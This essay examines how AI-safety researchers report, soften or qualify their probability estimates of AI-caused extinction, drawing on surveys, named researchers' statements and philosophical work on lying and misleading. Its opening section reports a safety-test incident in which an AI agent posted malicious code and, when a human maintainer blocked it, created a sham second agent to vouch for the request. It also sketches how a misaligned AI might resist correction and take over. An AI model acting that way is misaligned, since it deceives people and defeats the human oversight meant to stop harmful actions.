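# Stating or Softening Pessimistic Estimates of AI Risk

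## The dispute over stating high estimates of AI doom

Many people who work on AI safety think it likely or at least quite possible that advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently take power away from it. They disagree about how plainly to say so.

Suppose a researcher thinks an AI disaster is more likely than not. Three people ask her how bad things are: a student choosing a career, a colleague who will partly base his own estimate on hers, and a senator deciding whether the subject deserves a hearing. She could give them all the same answer, or she could soften it by conveying less risk than she believes there is, whether through a lower number, milder words, selective emphasis or silence. She might soften it for understandable reasons, such as worry that the student would despair or the senator would stop listening.

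Researchers have argued for years about whether to state or soften pessimistic estimates of AI risk. The dispute intensified in April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post titled "Death with Dignity". The dispute reached the national news in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and several people still working in the industry agreed with him.

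The argument for high estimates starts from the claim that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. They expect AI that surpasses people in science, business and war to follow soon after AI that merely matches them. They also expect it to pursue goals persistently, because finishing long, difficult tasks requires getting around obstacles.

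The concern is that an AI's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing its aims into code, and a model can learn to score well without acquiring the aims they intended. Field's (2026) *'Sock puppets'*, in Forbes Australia, reports an example that Paul Christiano, who led the early work on training models from human ratings, gave at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. A far more capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to stop people from correcting it, and might succeed. MIRI's researchers think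 extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods. Others accept most of this argument but estimate a much lower probability of extinction, often because they expect the methods to improve.

### What a p(doom) figure refers to

People in the field summarize such judgments in one number, p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They use the term loosely, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a skeptical piece, defines it as the probability of extinction alone. A figure means little unless the reader knows which event and time span it covers and what the speaker assumes governments and companies will do.

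High estimates of AI doom do not all refer to the same event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade; Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Two months later the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote of a "maybe 20%" chance within a year. His full sentence, quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), refers to AI misalignment stopping the reader from "going about life normally", through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. A war that most people survived would therefore count toward Shlegeris's estimate but not Hubinger's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given an estimate for a still broader event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation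 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him on a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which would plausibly include an engineered plague that people made with AI's help.

The time span can matter even more. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Hubinger's figure is similar but covers a decade. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over a decade comes to roughly 1% a year, while a 10% chance every year comes to about 65% over a decade (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Neither man assumed a constant rate, and Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so this only illustrates how far apart two similar figures can be. Retellings can also change the span. Shendruk quotes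 Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later turns it into a chance of destruction by 2030. Some speakers give no span, as when Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Estimates also depend on policy. Christiano's 10% becomes "significantly more" if developers race ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate is near 50% over three years if the AI labs take no proactive steps. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are conditional probabilities. A speaker's overall p(doom) is the average of their conditional estimates,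 weighted by how likely they think each policy is.

Averaging across scenarios can hide where researchers agree. In a hypothetical case, two researchers both put the chance of doom at 50% if companies race and 10% if they slow down. One thinks a race is 80% likely, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The other thinks a race is 30% likely and arrives at 22%. They agree about AI, and their overall estimates differ only because they disagree about politics. A senator would learn more from the 50% and 10% estimates than from either average, because senators have some influence over which policy is adopted.

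### Stated estimates, 2021 to 2026

Respondents to a survey at least answer the same question. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a small survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Only five MIRI researchers answered, and Bensinger has cautioned that they may be more or less pessimistic than the rest of the staff. The relevant question also covered more than extinction. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

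The best-known surveys cover AI researchers in general. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the third, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. The 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

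| Date | Who | Figure | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98% | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intend; no time span | *Existential risk from AI survey results* |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization; no time span | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
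| October 2023 | AI researchers (1,321 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment; no time span | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| 2024, out in September 2026 | 1,580 AI researchers | At least 10%, from over half | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Alexander |
| By 2026 | Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50% | A bare p(doom); the figure circulates without event or date | His personal blog |
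| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Zeteo |
| November 2026 | Buck Shlegeris | About 20% | Death, enslavement or severe disruption from AI misalignment within a year | Wennerberg |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, at the Hinton Lectures | "High risk" | AI takeover within three years | Field |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, on Patel's podcast | About 10% | AI takeover within one year; more if developers race | Constantin |

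Ordinary AI researchers may have become more alarmed, but the two survey rows do not establish it. Grace's team asks several versions of the extinction question, and reported that in 2023 the share of respondents giving at least 10% already ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore be almost no change.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities, polled in February 2026, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer from the audience at a public Harvard event on the subject, polled beforehand, was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* partly attributes the gap between this audience and Grace's researchers to self-selection, since worried people are more likely to attend.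 The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which changes the assumed policy, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes to Christiano the 20% sentence that the table lists under Shlegeris's name. The attribution to Christiano is almost certainly a mistake, because Wennerberg had quoted the sentence as Shlegeris's five days earlier and described a New York Times reporter's reply to Shlegeris's post.

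Skeptics doubt that such numbers belong in a table at all. Shendruk objects that no data support Hubinger's 10% and that stating it as a percentage makes it seem scientific. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in one of Grace's surveys and regretted it, complains that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction and left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and it applies to half the rows above. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, so a p(doom) can only be a degree of belief. That is a good reason to distrust the precision of 16.2%, but it does not resolve the researcher's difficulty with the student, because she still holds the belief and he has still asked about it.

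### The parties and their reasons

MIRI, a nonprofit, argues for a halt to frontier AI development, and its leaders Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It usually favors bluntness in public statements about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work. MIRI's side often accuses people in Open Philanthropy's circle of being too cautious in public. The AI companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the systems and employ many of the researchers who worry about them. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI want development paused or stopped, and Stop AI's posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective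 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

These groups do not divide neatly by the size of their estimates. Karnofsky's 50% is not far below the lower MIRI answers from 2021, and Hubinger works for a company MIRI would like to see stop.

Those who favor softening high estimates, or at least wording them carefully, fear that people who think the cause is nearly lost will work less hard for it, that talented newcomers will choose another field, and that politicians will dismiss anyone who sounds like a prophet. Those who favor stating the estimates plainly reply that a person who gives an estimate owes the listener the real one. They add that colleagues who soften their estimates for one another end up not knowing what others in the field think, and that a speaker whom the public catches understating a danger will have trouble being taken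 seriously later.

Researchers can publicly express concern about AI risk without giving an estimate. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Because the sentence contains no probability or date, researchers who put the risk at 5% and at 95% could both honestly sign it, and readers could not tell from the signatures which estimate each held.

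Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, once said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he told an audience that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Bensinger and colleagues quote both remarks. Hinton may have softened the lower figure for governments, or it may be his sincere estimate after giving weight to colleagues who worry less than he does. A government that heard only the 10% figure could not tell which.

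## What makes a report of one's estimate honest

Hinton told his 2024 audience that he thought the risk was more than 50%, then added that he does not say so "because there are other people who think it's less". He said a figure reflecting the opinions of everybody he knows would be about 10 to 20%. So he had two estimates, and a government asking for his opinion could reasonably want either.

An inside view is the estimate a person reaches from their own model of the problem, before giving weight to what others think. An all-things-considered view also weighs other people's judgments and base rates, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. A person can sincerely hold both. For example, a doctor who sees a tumour on a scan and then learns that four experienced colleagues see nothing may still see it when she looks again, but she would be unwise to remain as confident that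 it is there.

### Five true answers

The researcher facing the student, the colleague and the senator needs some numbers. Say she puts the chance of doom at 70% if nothing changes and at 5% if governments sign and enforce a treaty restricting AI development. She thinks a treaty has a 20% chance. Her inside view is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57%. She also knows that the median estimate in her field is 15%, and she sees no strong reason to think the others are worse judges than she is, so she gives their median half the weight: 0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 15% = 36%. (The method matters a little. Some forecasters average log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not, and she would then get 33%.)

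She can now truthfully answer "70%", "57%", "36%", "above 10%" or "a real possibility", and her listeners will get very different ideas of what she thinks depending on which answer she gives.

Her 70% estimate applies only if there is no treaty, and people who repeat a figure tend to drop the condition. A senator who hears only "70%" will take it for her overall estimate, which is 13 points lower. If she instead tells him that she puts the risk at 70% without a treaty and 5% with one, he learns that she thinks a treaty would remove most of the danger.

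He learns from "57%" that her own analysis makes doom more likely than not, but not why. A footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. If most experts mean "won't" and everybody hears "can't", the high numbers could lead people to give up and so make the predictions come true. The footnote recommends giving several probabilities, one for each response that society could choose. In 2023, Christiano gave separate probabilities for different events instead of different policies. As *If Anyone Builds It* records, he gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough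 to make human labor obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period.

But 57% is the right number to give the colleague, because he intends to average her estimate with the field's median. If she tells him 57%, he gets 36%. If she tells him 36% without mentioning that she has already mixed in the median, he gets 25.5%, which gives the median three quarters of the weight. Although 36% is an estimate she really holds, he would misunderstand what her own work had led her to think.

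"36%" is the better answer for the student, at least if he wants to rely on her judgment. It is the figure she would bet on, and he will correctly infer that she thinks humanity will probably survive. He may also wrongly infer that her technical analysis points towards survival. A student who wants to check her arguments himself should hear the 57% as well.

"Above 10%" is true of both her views. But people expect someone who knows the answer to be as informative as the question requires, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued in his theory of conversation. The senator will therefore think of something like 10 or 15%, because a person who believed 36% would surely have said "above 30%". Hubinger's "above 10%" is unclear in the same way, since it could mean 11% or 60%. The phrase works better for a group, as a minimum that people with very different estimates can all endorse. Jan Leike, now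 at Anthropic, gave a safer version in 2023 when he put his p(doom) at more than 10% and less than 90%, a range that nobody will mistake for 11%.

"A real possibility" is true at 2% and at 90%. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described this problem in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He and his colleagues had agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", but when he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The figure of about 10% over a year came two months later, and until then readers could have taken him to mean 1% or 40%. Shlegeris's wording, "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)",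 avoids this ambiguity by including a number.

Refusing to give a number differs from hiding one behind a vague word. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes an earlier interview in which a journalist asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and placed it somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said that it was "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Listeners couldn't infer a number from that, so they didn't come away with a wrong one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more forthcoming in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he doubted anyone had a good estimate. If he meant it, that range was his honest estimate, even if planners could make little use of it.

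### Harder cases

Yudkowsky had suggested that the milder phrasings common among effective altruists, such as that superintelligence might well kill everyone but it is hard to tell, owe a lot to worry about what one can say in polite company. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy, replied that his own inside view had been close to Yudkowsky's since 2010. On that view, anyone who built superintelligence in roughly present conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everybody. His all-things-considered view, which includes reference classes and partial deference to many other people who have thought about the subject, was more agnostic and had not consistently been above "probably". He attributed his difference with Yudkowsky mainly to how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies, and much less to social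 effects on what they say.

An outsider cannot tell from one mild sentence whether to believe Muehlhauser's denial, because epistemic modesty and timidity would produce the same sentence. Two things make the denial more believable. He stated both views, so readers can use whichever they need. He also said that people who hold Yudkowsky's position should argue for it loudly and repeatedly, which would be an odd request if the position embarrassed him. However, deferring to others does not remove social pressure. If the people he defers to have softened what they say, he will treat their caution as evidence about AI, and his all-things-considered estimate could be sincere but still too low.

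Hinton's case is less clear than Muehlhauser's because he often gives only the lower figure. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knows how to make one properly, and that 1% would be silly. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he used to expect a disaster in 30 to 50 years, if at all, and now thinks it might come within ten. The presenter was audibly shocked by the 10%. By the following month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's 10 to 20% as unscientific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer that he was not making a specific prediction but pointing to a serious risk, since nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

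A figure of 10% supports the bus argument as well as 50% would, but it may not represent Hinton's opinion as well. As reported, he didn't mention the figure above 50% in either interview, and *Newsnight* viewers probably concluded that his own analysis gave about one in ten. He may have changed his mind since 2024. If he hasn't, those viewers were right about the figure he reaches after listening to everybody but wrong about the one his own reasoning gives. His 2024 wording also leaves some doubt about whether he believed the higher figure, since "I don't say that because" introduces a reason for not *saying* something. Muehlhauser left no such doubt, because he gave a reason for not *believing* it.

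In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's public messaging, one commenter proposed that spokespeople give the range of expert estimates instead of leading with their own. He thought that near-certainty of doom sounds crazy to the public, and that "some experts think 99%, others think 1%" would alarm people enough. He added that a person who reports only their own number is less trustworthy as a guide to public policy than one who reports the range. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI does not claim to speak for anyone else, and that it is dishonest for a speaker who is sure to say "we're really not sure". The commenter replied that by "we" he meant humanity, and that accurately reporting other people's opinions is as honest as reporting one's own.

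Both have a point. A policymaker needs to know the spread of estimates, and MIRI's confidence is unusual even among worried researchers. But a listener who hears only "between 1% and 99%" from an expert will normally assume her own estimate is somewhere in the middle. If it is 98%, she has knowingly let him believe something false about her view. She can easily prevent this by saying that estimates in the field run from 1% to 99% and that hers is near the top. With that addition, the commenter's proposal would no longer raise any question of honesty, though he could still object to MIRI's tone.

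### How readers misjudge true statements

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, posted a short critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which he called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger published a reply that treated MacAskill as nearly complacent. He had taken him to be saying that alignment was going well, the leading companies were sensible, and nothing special needed doing. Shlegeris, shocked by this, told Bensinger that MacAskill thinks the situation is pretty scary and the companies reckless, with perhaps a 5% overall chance of AI takeover.

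Bensinger explained that the phrase "enormously important" had hardly stuck out to him. Coming from someone he remembered as an optimist, it "might have been a polite way of saying" that the chance was 1 in 10,000 and still among the most serious risks society faces. The phrase is compatible with both that estimate and one of 5%, which is 500 times higher.

They did not agree on whose fault this was. Shlegeris thought the text itself ruled out Bensinger's reading, and pointed out that AI models he had consulted thought so too. He added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine". Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, but maintained that MacAskill had played down some of his worries and that most readers of the review would be misled in the same direction. He would have felt far better about it, he said,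 had MacAskill added one sentence about how valuable it would be to have the option of slowing AI development down. Shlegeris's answer was that the book had chosen to foreground its strongest claim, that superintelligence on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone, so a reviewer could fairly spend his space disputing that. (The 5% was Shlegeris's account; MacAskill had not confirmed it when they spoke.)

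Bensinger's complaint is about proportion. Most of the review attacked a case for extreme alarm, so some readers will infer that its author feels little alarm, even if he includes a sentence to the contrary. A number would have helped, such as "I put it at about 5%, which is far too high." Bensinger would still have had plenty to dispute, but he wouldn't have had to guess the author's estimate.

Readers may doubt the sincerity of even a numerical estimate if the tone seems wrong for it. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger reported a possible human extinction in the tone one might use to mention that many Anthropic employees like a particular card game. He thinks Shlegeris's 20% had the opposite fault, because it was buried under paragraphs of dry qualifiers. He assumes that both men are sincere, but thinks they have so much trouble convincing others because a person who really expected a 10–50%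 chance of extinction next year would be beside himself. He notes that nobody accuses the Stop AI protesters of not meaning what they say. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found a similar reaction to Hubinger, with many people taking his post for either a disastrous communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

Hubinger had anticipated this problem and written that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, though that did not help much. Wennerberg is probably right that listeners use emotion as evidence of belief, but it is poor evidence. Surgeons and soldiers discuss death calmly, and someone who has thought about extinction every working day for years will not sound like someone who has just heard of it. The researcher would be less honest if she acted out a panic she does not feel. She can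 tell the senator that she has grown used to the idea and that her calm does not mean she doubts it.

### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

Suppose the researcher decides that the senator should not find out how worried she is. She could lie and say she puts the chance at 5%. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) defines lying, roughly, as saying something one believes to be false in a setting where one vouches for the truth of what one says. This definition can cover a witness's testimony to a committee, but not an actor's lines on stage.

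She can also mislead him by saying something true. If he asks how bad things are, she might answer, "With a good treaty, I would put it at 5%." She believes this, but if she says no more, he will think her overall estimate is 5%.

Or she can leave extinction out. How much this misleads him depends on what he expects to hear. If the hearing is about cyberattacks, he will infer nothing from her silence on extinction. But if he has asked what worries her most and she talks about cyberattacks, he will infer that extinction worries her less. Soares is addressing this kind of silence when he calls for courage and asks people to name their real worry plainly at least once.

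Selective emphasis is harder to identify. She might put the 57% on page 31 of a forty-page submission and devote the other pages to hiring algorithms. The submission would contain her estimate and no false statements, but the senator's staff would still judge her priorities by the page count. No single document proves anything, because every writer has to choose what to put first, but a series of documents can show a pattern.

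Finally, she may ask for less than she wants. For example, she might want a treaty but ask for mandatory safety testing because she thinks a treaty has no chance this year. A request doesn't report an estimate, so it can't be a false report. It is misleading only if she lets the senator conclude that testing would satisfy her.

Saul argues that misleading someone is as bad as lying to them, though many people feel it is not, perhaps because the listener draws the false conclusion himself. In one of her examples, a man cooks a meal in peanut oil for a guest with a peanut allergy. When the guest asks, he truthfully says he put no peanuts in it. It would be absurd to think better of him for choosing his words carefully. Saul makes an exception for settings such as a courtroom, where the opposing lawyer's job is to press a witness on whatever the answers leave out. A Senate hearing is a little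 like a courtroom, but few senators know enough about AI to ask the researcher whether her 5% assumed a treaty. So if she believes the risk is 36% and says "above 10%" to make a senator think of 10%, that is no better than saying "about 10%".

Stephen John, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues in a 2018 article subtitled *Against Transparency, Openness, Sincerity and Honesty* that she need not therefore tell everyone everything. He points out that members of the public judge scientists partly by mistaken ideas of how science works. They may think, for example, that real scientists never disagree or behave like partisans. When they learn how research actually goes, as many did when hackers published climate scientists' emails in 2009, they may lose trust in findings that deserve it, so more openness can leave them with fewer true beliefs.

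If the researcher tells the senator that estimates in her field run from below 1% to 98%, he may decide that nobody knows anything and stop listening, though a range like that is itself alarming. John's argument gives her a good reason to explain the range before she states it, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding information about AI than about climate science. Climate scientists can leave out a confusing detail and still pass on a conclusion that a large body of evidence supports. There is no comparable conclusion about p(doom), and the disagreement is a large part of what a senator needs to know.

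### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists had a version of this argument long before. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that the scientific method binds scientists to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But scientists are also human beings, he said, who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need broad public support and therefore a lot of press coverage. He concluded that "we have to offer up scary scenarios", make simple, dramatic statements, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. Each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

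Schneider's opponents quoted the middle of his statement for years and usually left off the end. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon misquoted him in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied in the newsletter that he had been complaining about soundbite journalism, which leaves no time to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they also keep a hierarchy of longer writings, from editorials to books, where readers can find the caveats. He also urged scientists who offer probabilities to make clear which are subjective and to explain the basis for each.

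The full remark is much better than the clipped one, but it still has problems. Schneider did say "we have to" make little mention of doubts, and a scientist who does that is being selective, even if he dislikes the system that pushes him to it. "I hope that means being both" does not tell a scientist what to do when he cannot be both effective and honest. Schneider was under pressure to sound more certain of danger than he was. An AI researcher who fears for her credibility with politicians is under pressure to sound less certain of danger than she is, and both of them can give in without saying anything false.

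His remedies apply well here. Hinton's bus is the sort of metaphor he had in mind, since a passenger can stay off without believing that the bus *will* crash. The blogger Scott Alexander supplied the inventory in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He wrote it after someone misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, so that he would have one place to send people who asked. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs before giving it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A journalist can still quote one figure alone, but a reader can look up what it referred to.

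### "Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy"

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had founded the AI safety company Conjecture, published "Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy", an attack on people who wanted AI development to stop but would not say so in public. According to the essay, these people reason that stopping would be great but is infeasible and outside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without others dismissing them as extreme. They think anyone who asks for it will lose influence over the things that *are* feasible, so it is best to be tactical while avoiding outright falsehoods.

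Leahy and Alfour call this lying. By their definition, people lie when they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever they intend and however it feels to them. They call it lying for personal gain when people do it to gain influence.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add particular safeguards as their models reach particular levels of capability. Anthropic had published one the month before, and Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was promoting the idea. Leahy and Alfour complained that many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they stated their private belief that a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI, and they called Christiano's the "loudest silence". They said this imbalance had done harm in their own meetings,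 where people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and thought there was an acceptable way to continue. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as an extreme demand, and ARC had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground".

They wanted a norm of stating one's true beliefs about grave matters in public. They argued that a speaker who shades the truth misleads potential allies along with opponents, and that leaders who do it teach their staff to do the same. They thought the safety community was partly responsible for the Overton window, since each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. They imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy announcing together that in a sane world AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. Researchers inside the companies would then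 repeat it, and coordination could begin. They held that one should be honest even if honesty seems, from where one stands, to raise the chance of doom.

The most popular comment on the EA Forum objected to the word "lying". The commenter wrote that most people don't call it lying when someone keeps a belief to himself, and that "mislead" would have made the point without forcing opponents to defend themselves against a loaded word. He also argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it can pass, as long as he doesn't misstate his preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a person can think that a perfect society would pause AI and still think scaling policies are the better thing to ask for in this one. Another commenter called the objection pedantic and said it distracted from the substance.

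The counterexample is correct, but it weakens the essay less than it seems to. Leahy and Alfour complained that people had misstated or buried their preference for the $20, so the argument depends on what particular people believed and whether their audiences could find out. Christiano, at least, campaigned for the $15 honestly, because he made his own view public. That same month, in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation*, he wrote that the risk from rapid AI development was very large, that even very good scaling policies would not remove it, and that an effectively enforced global pause would reduce it further. He added that a pause would be hard to achieve and costly, and that he did not want it to be the only option. Leahy and Alfour's only evidence about the others was private conversations with unnamed researchers and executives, which nobody else can check.

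Alfour returned to the definition in a follow-up post but did not discuss the minimum wage. He defined a lie as any communication of "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He included omission, misdirection, technically true double-speak, and even accidental cases. He allowed that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and that the public has no right to the truth about people's private lives. He used "liar" to mean someone who predictably behaves this way, even if only while holding a certain job. He admitted that some of his usage was non-standard, but gave no weight to critics' argument that omissions cannot be lies because people have to add the words "of omission".

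Alfour's definition of lying is too broad. It would make MacAskill's review a lie if Bensinger is right about how most readers would take it, even though MacAskill may have expected everyone to read "enormously important" as a warning. An honest mistake about one's audience is a different fault from a plan to deceive it, and using one harsh word for both invites the quarrels over words that took up so much of the comment thread. But Alfour was right to look at what the listener ends up believing, because the researcher's sentence about the treaty is accurate and still leaves the senator with a false belief about her.

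### A test for the speaker

The speaker can ask herself whether the listener will come away believing something she thinks is false, either about AI or about her own opinion of it. She is responsible for misunderstandings she could have foreseen and for any she later notices and doesn't correct, but not for every strange reading.

Asking for the second best passes the test if she admits, at least when asked, that she would prefer more. Declining to give a number also passes if she makes clear that she is declining. Hinton's "That's all I'll say" told his interviewer almost nothing, but it passes because the test forbids deception and doesn't require anyone to be informative. Telling the senator "above 10%" fails if she believes 36%. Telling the colleague "36%" when he is about to average it with the median also fails, unless she tells him how she arrived at it.

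A short answer can pass with all three listeners: "My own analysis gives 57%, which combines 70% if nothing changes and 5% with a treaty, which I don't expect. Most people in my field give lower estimates, and allowing for that I'd say 36%." If she doubts that the senator has understood, she can ask him how he would describe her view to a colleague. If he says "about 10%", she can still correct him.

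## The argument that optimism for morale corrupts shared beliefs

The researcher could soften her estimate for her own benefit before she softens it for anyone else. She thinks doom is more likely than not, and she may find it easier to work on preventing it each day if she assumes that her current project will succeed. In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that people who do this damage their own judgment and that of everyone who relies on them.

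His argument has several steps. People who adopt a hopeful assumption to keep up their morale start to reason from it, and because beliefs depend on one another, one false belief produces others. Researchers also believe things partly because other informed people do, so one person's comforting mistake spreads to everybody's estimates. A group that is wrong about AI then chooses worse plans for surviving it. Any of these steps could fail. For example, a researcher might keep her hopeful assumption apart from her other beliefs, or keep it so private that nobody else picks it up.

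### The April 2022 post

Yudkowsky wrote the post as an exchange with an imaginary questioner. He put humanity's chance of survival near zero and suggested that people paralyzed by such odds aim to improve them slightly instead of counting on success. He called this dying with dignity. The questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether he should act as if it will work, since everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. This has some logic, because if nothing he does matters in the futures where the scheme fails, he can ignore those futures when he decides what to do.

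One of Yudkowsky's objections is that people don't stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Suppose the researcher assumes that AI progress will slow down, then that the leading companies will cooperate, then that her method will work on much larger models, and so on. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, she is planning for half of the possible futures after one assumption and about 3% of them after five (0.5⁵), and she probably hasn't kept track of the decline. Yudkowsky thought that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once.

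He also distrusted first impressions of a plan. He wrote that in a field as new and unforgiving as AI alignment, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance, and even one that fully convinced him might work half the time. People who dismiss objections to their plan because "we're all doomed" otherwise also use up money and talent that more realistic projects need. His most basic objection was that such a bet wouldn't be what saves humanity. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because some people kept seeing the situation as it was, noticed when part of their gloomy model turned out to be wrong, and were ready to take advantage. Someone who has spent years assuming that her own scheme will be the good surprise is badly placed to notice a different one.

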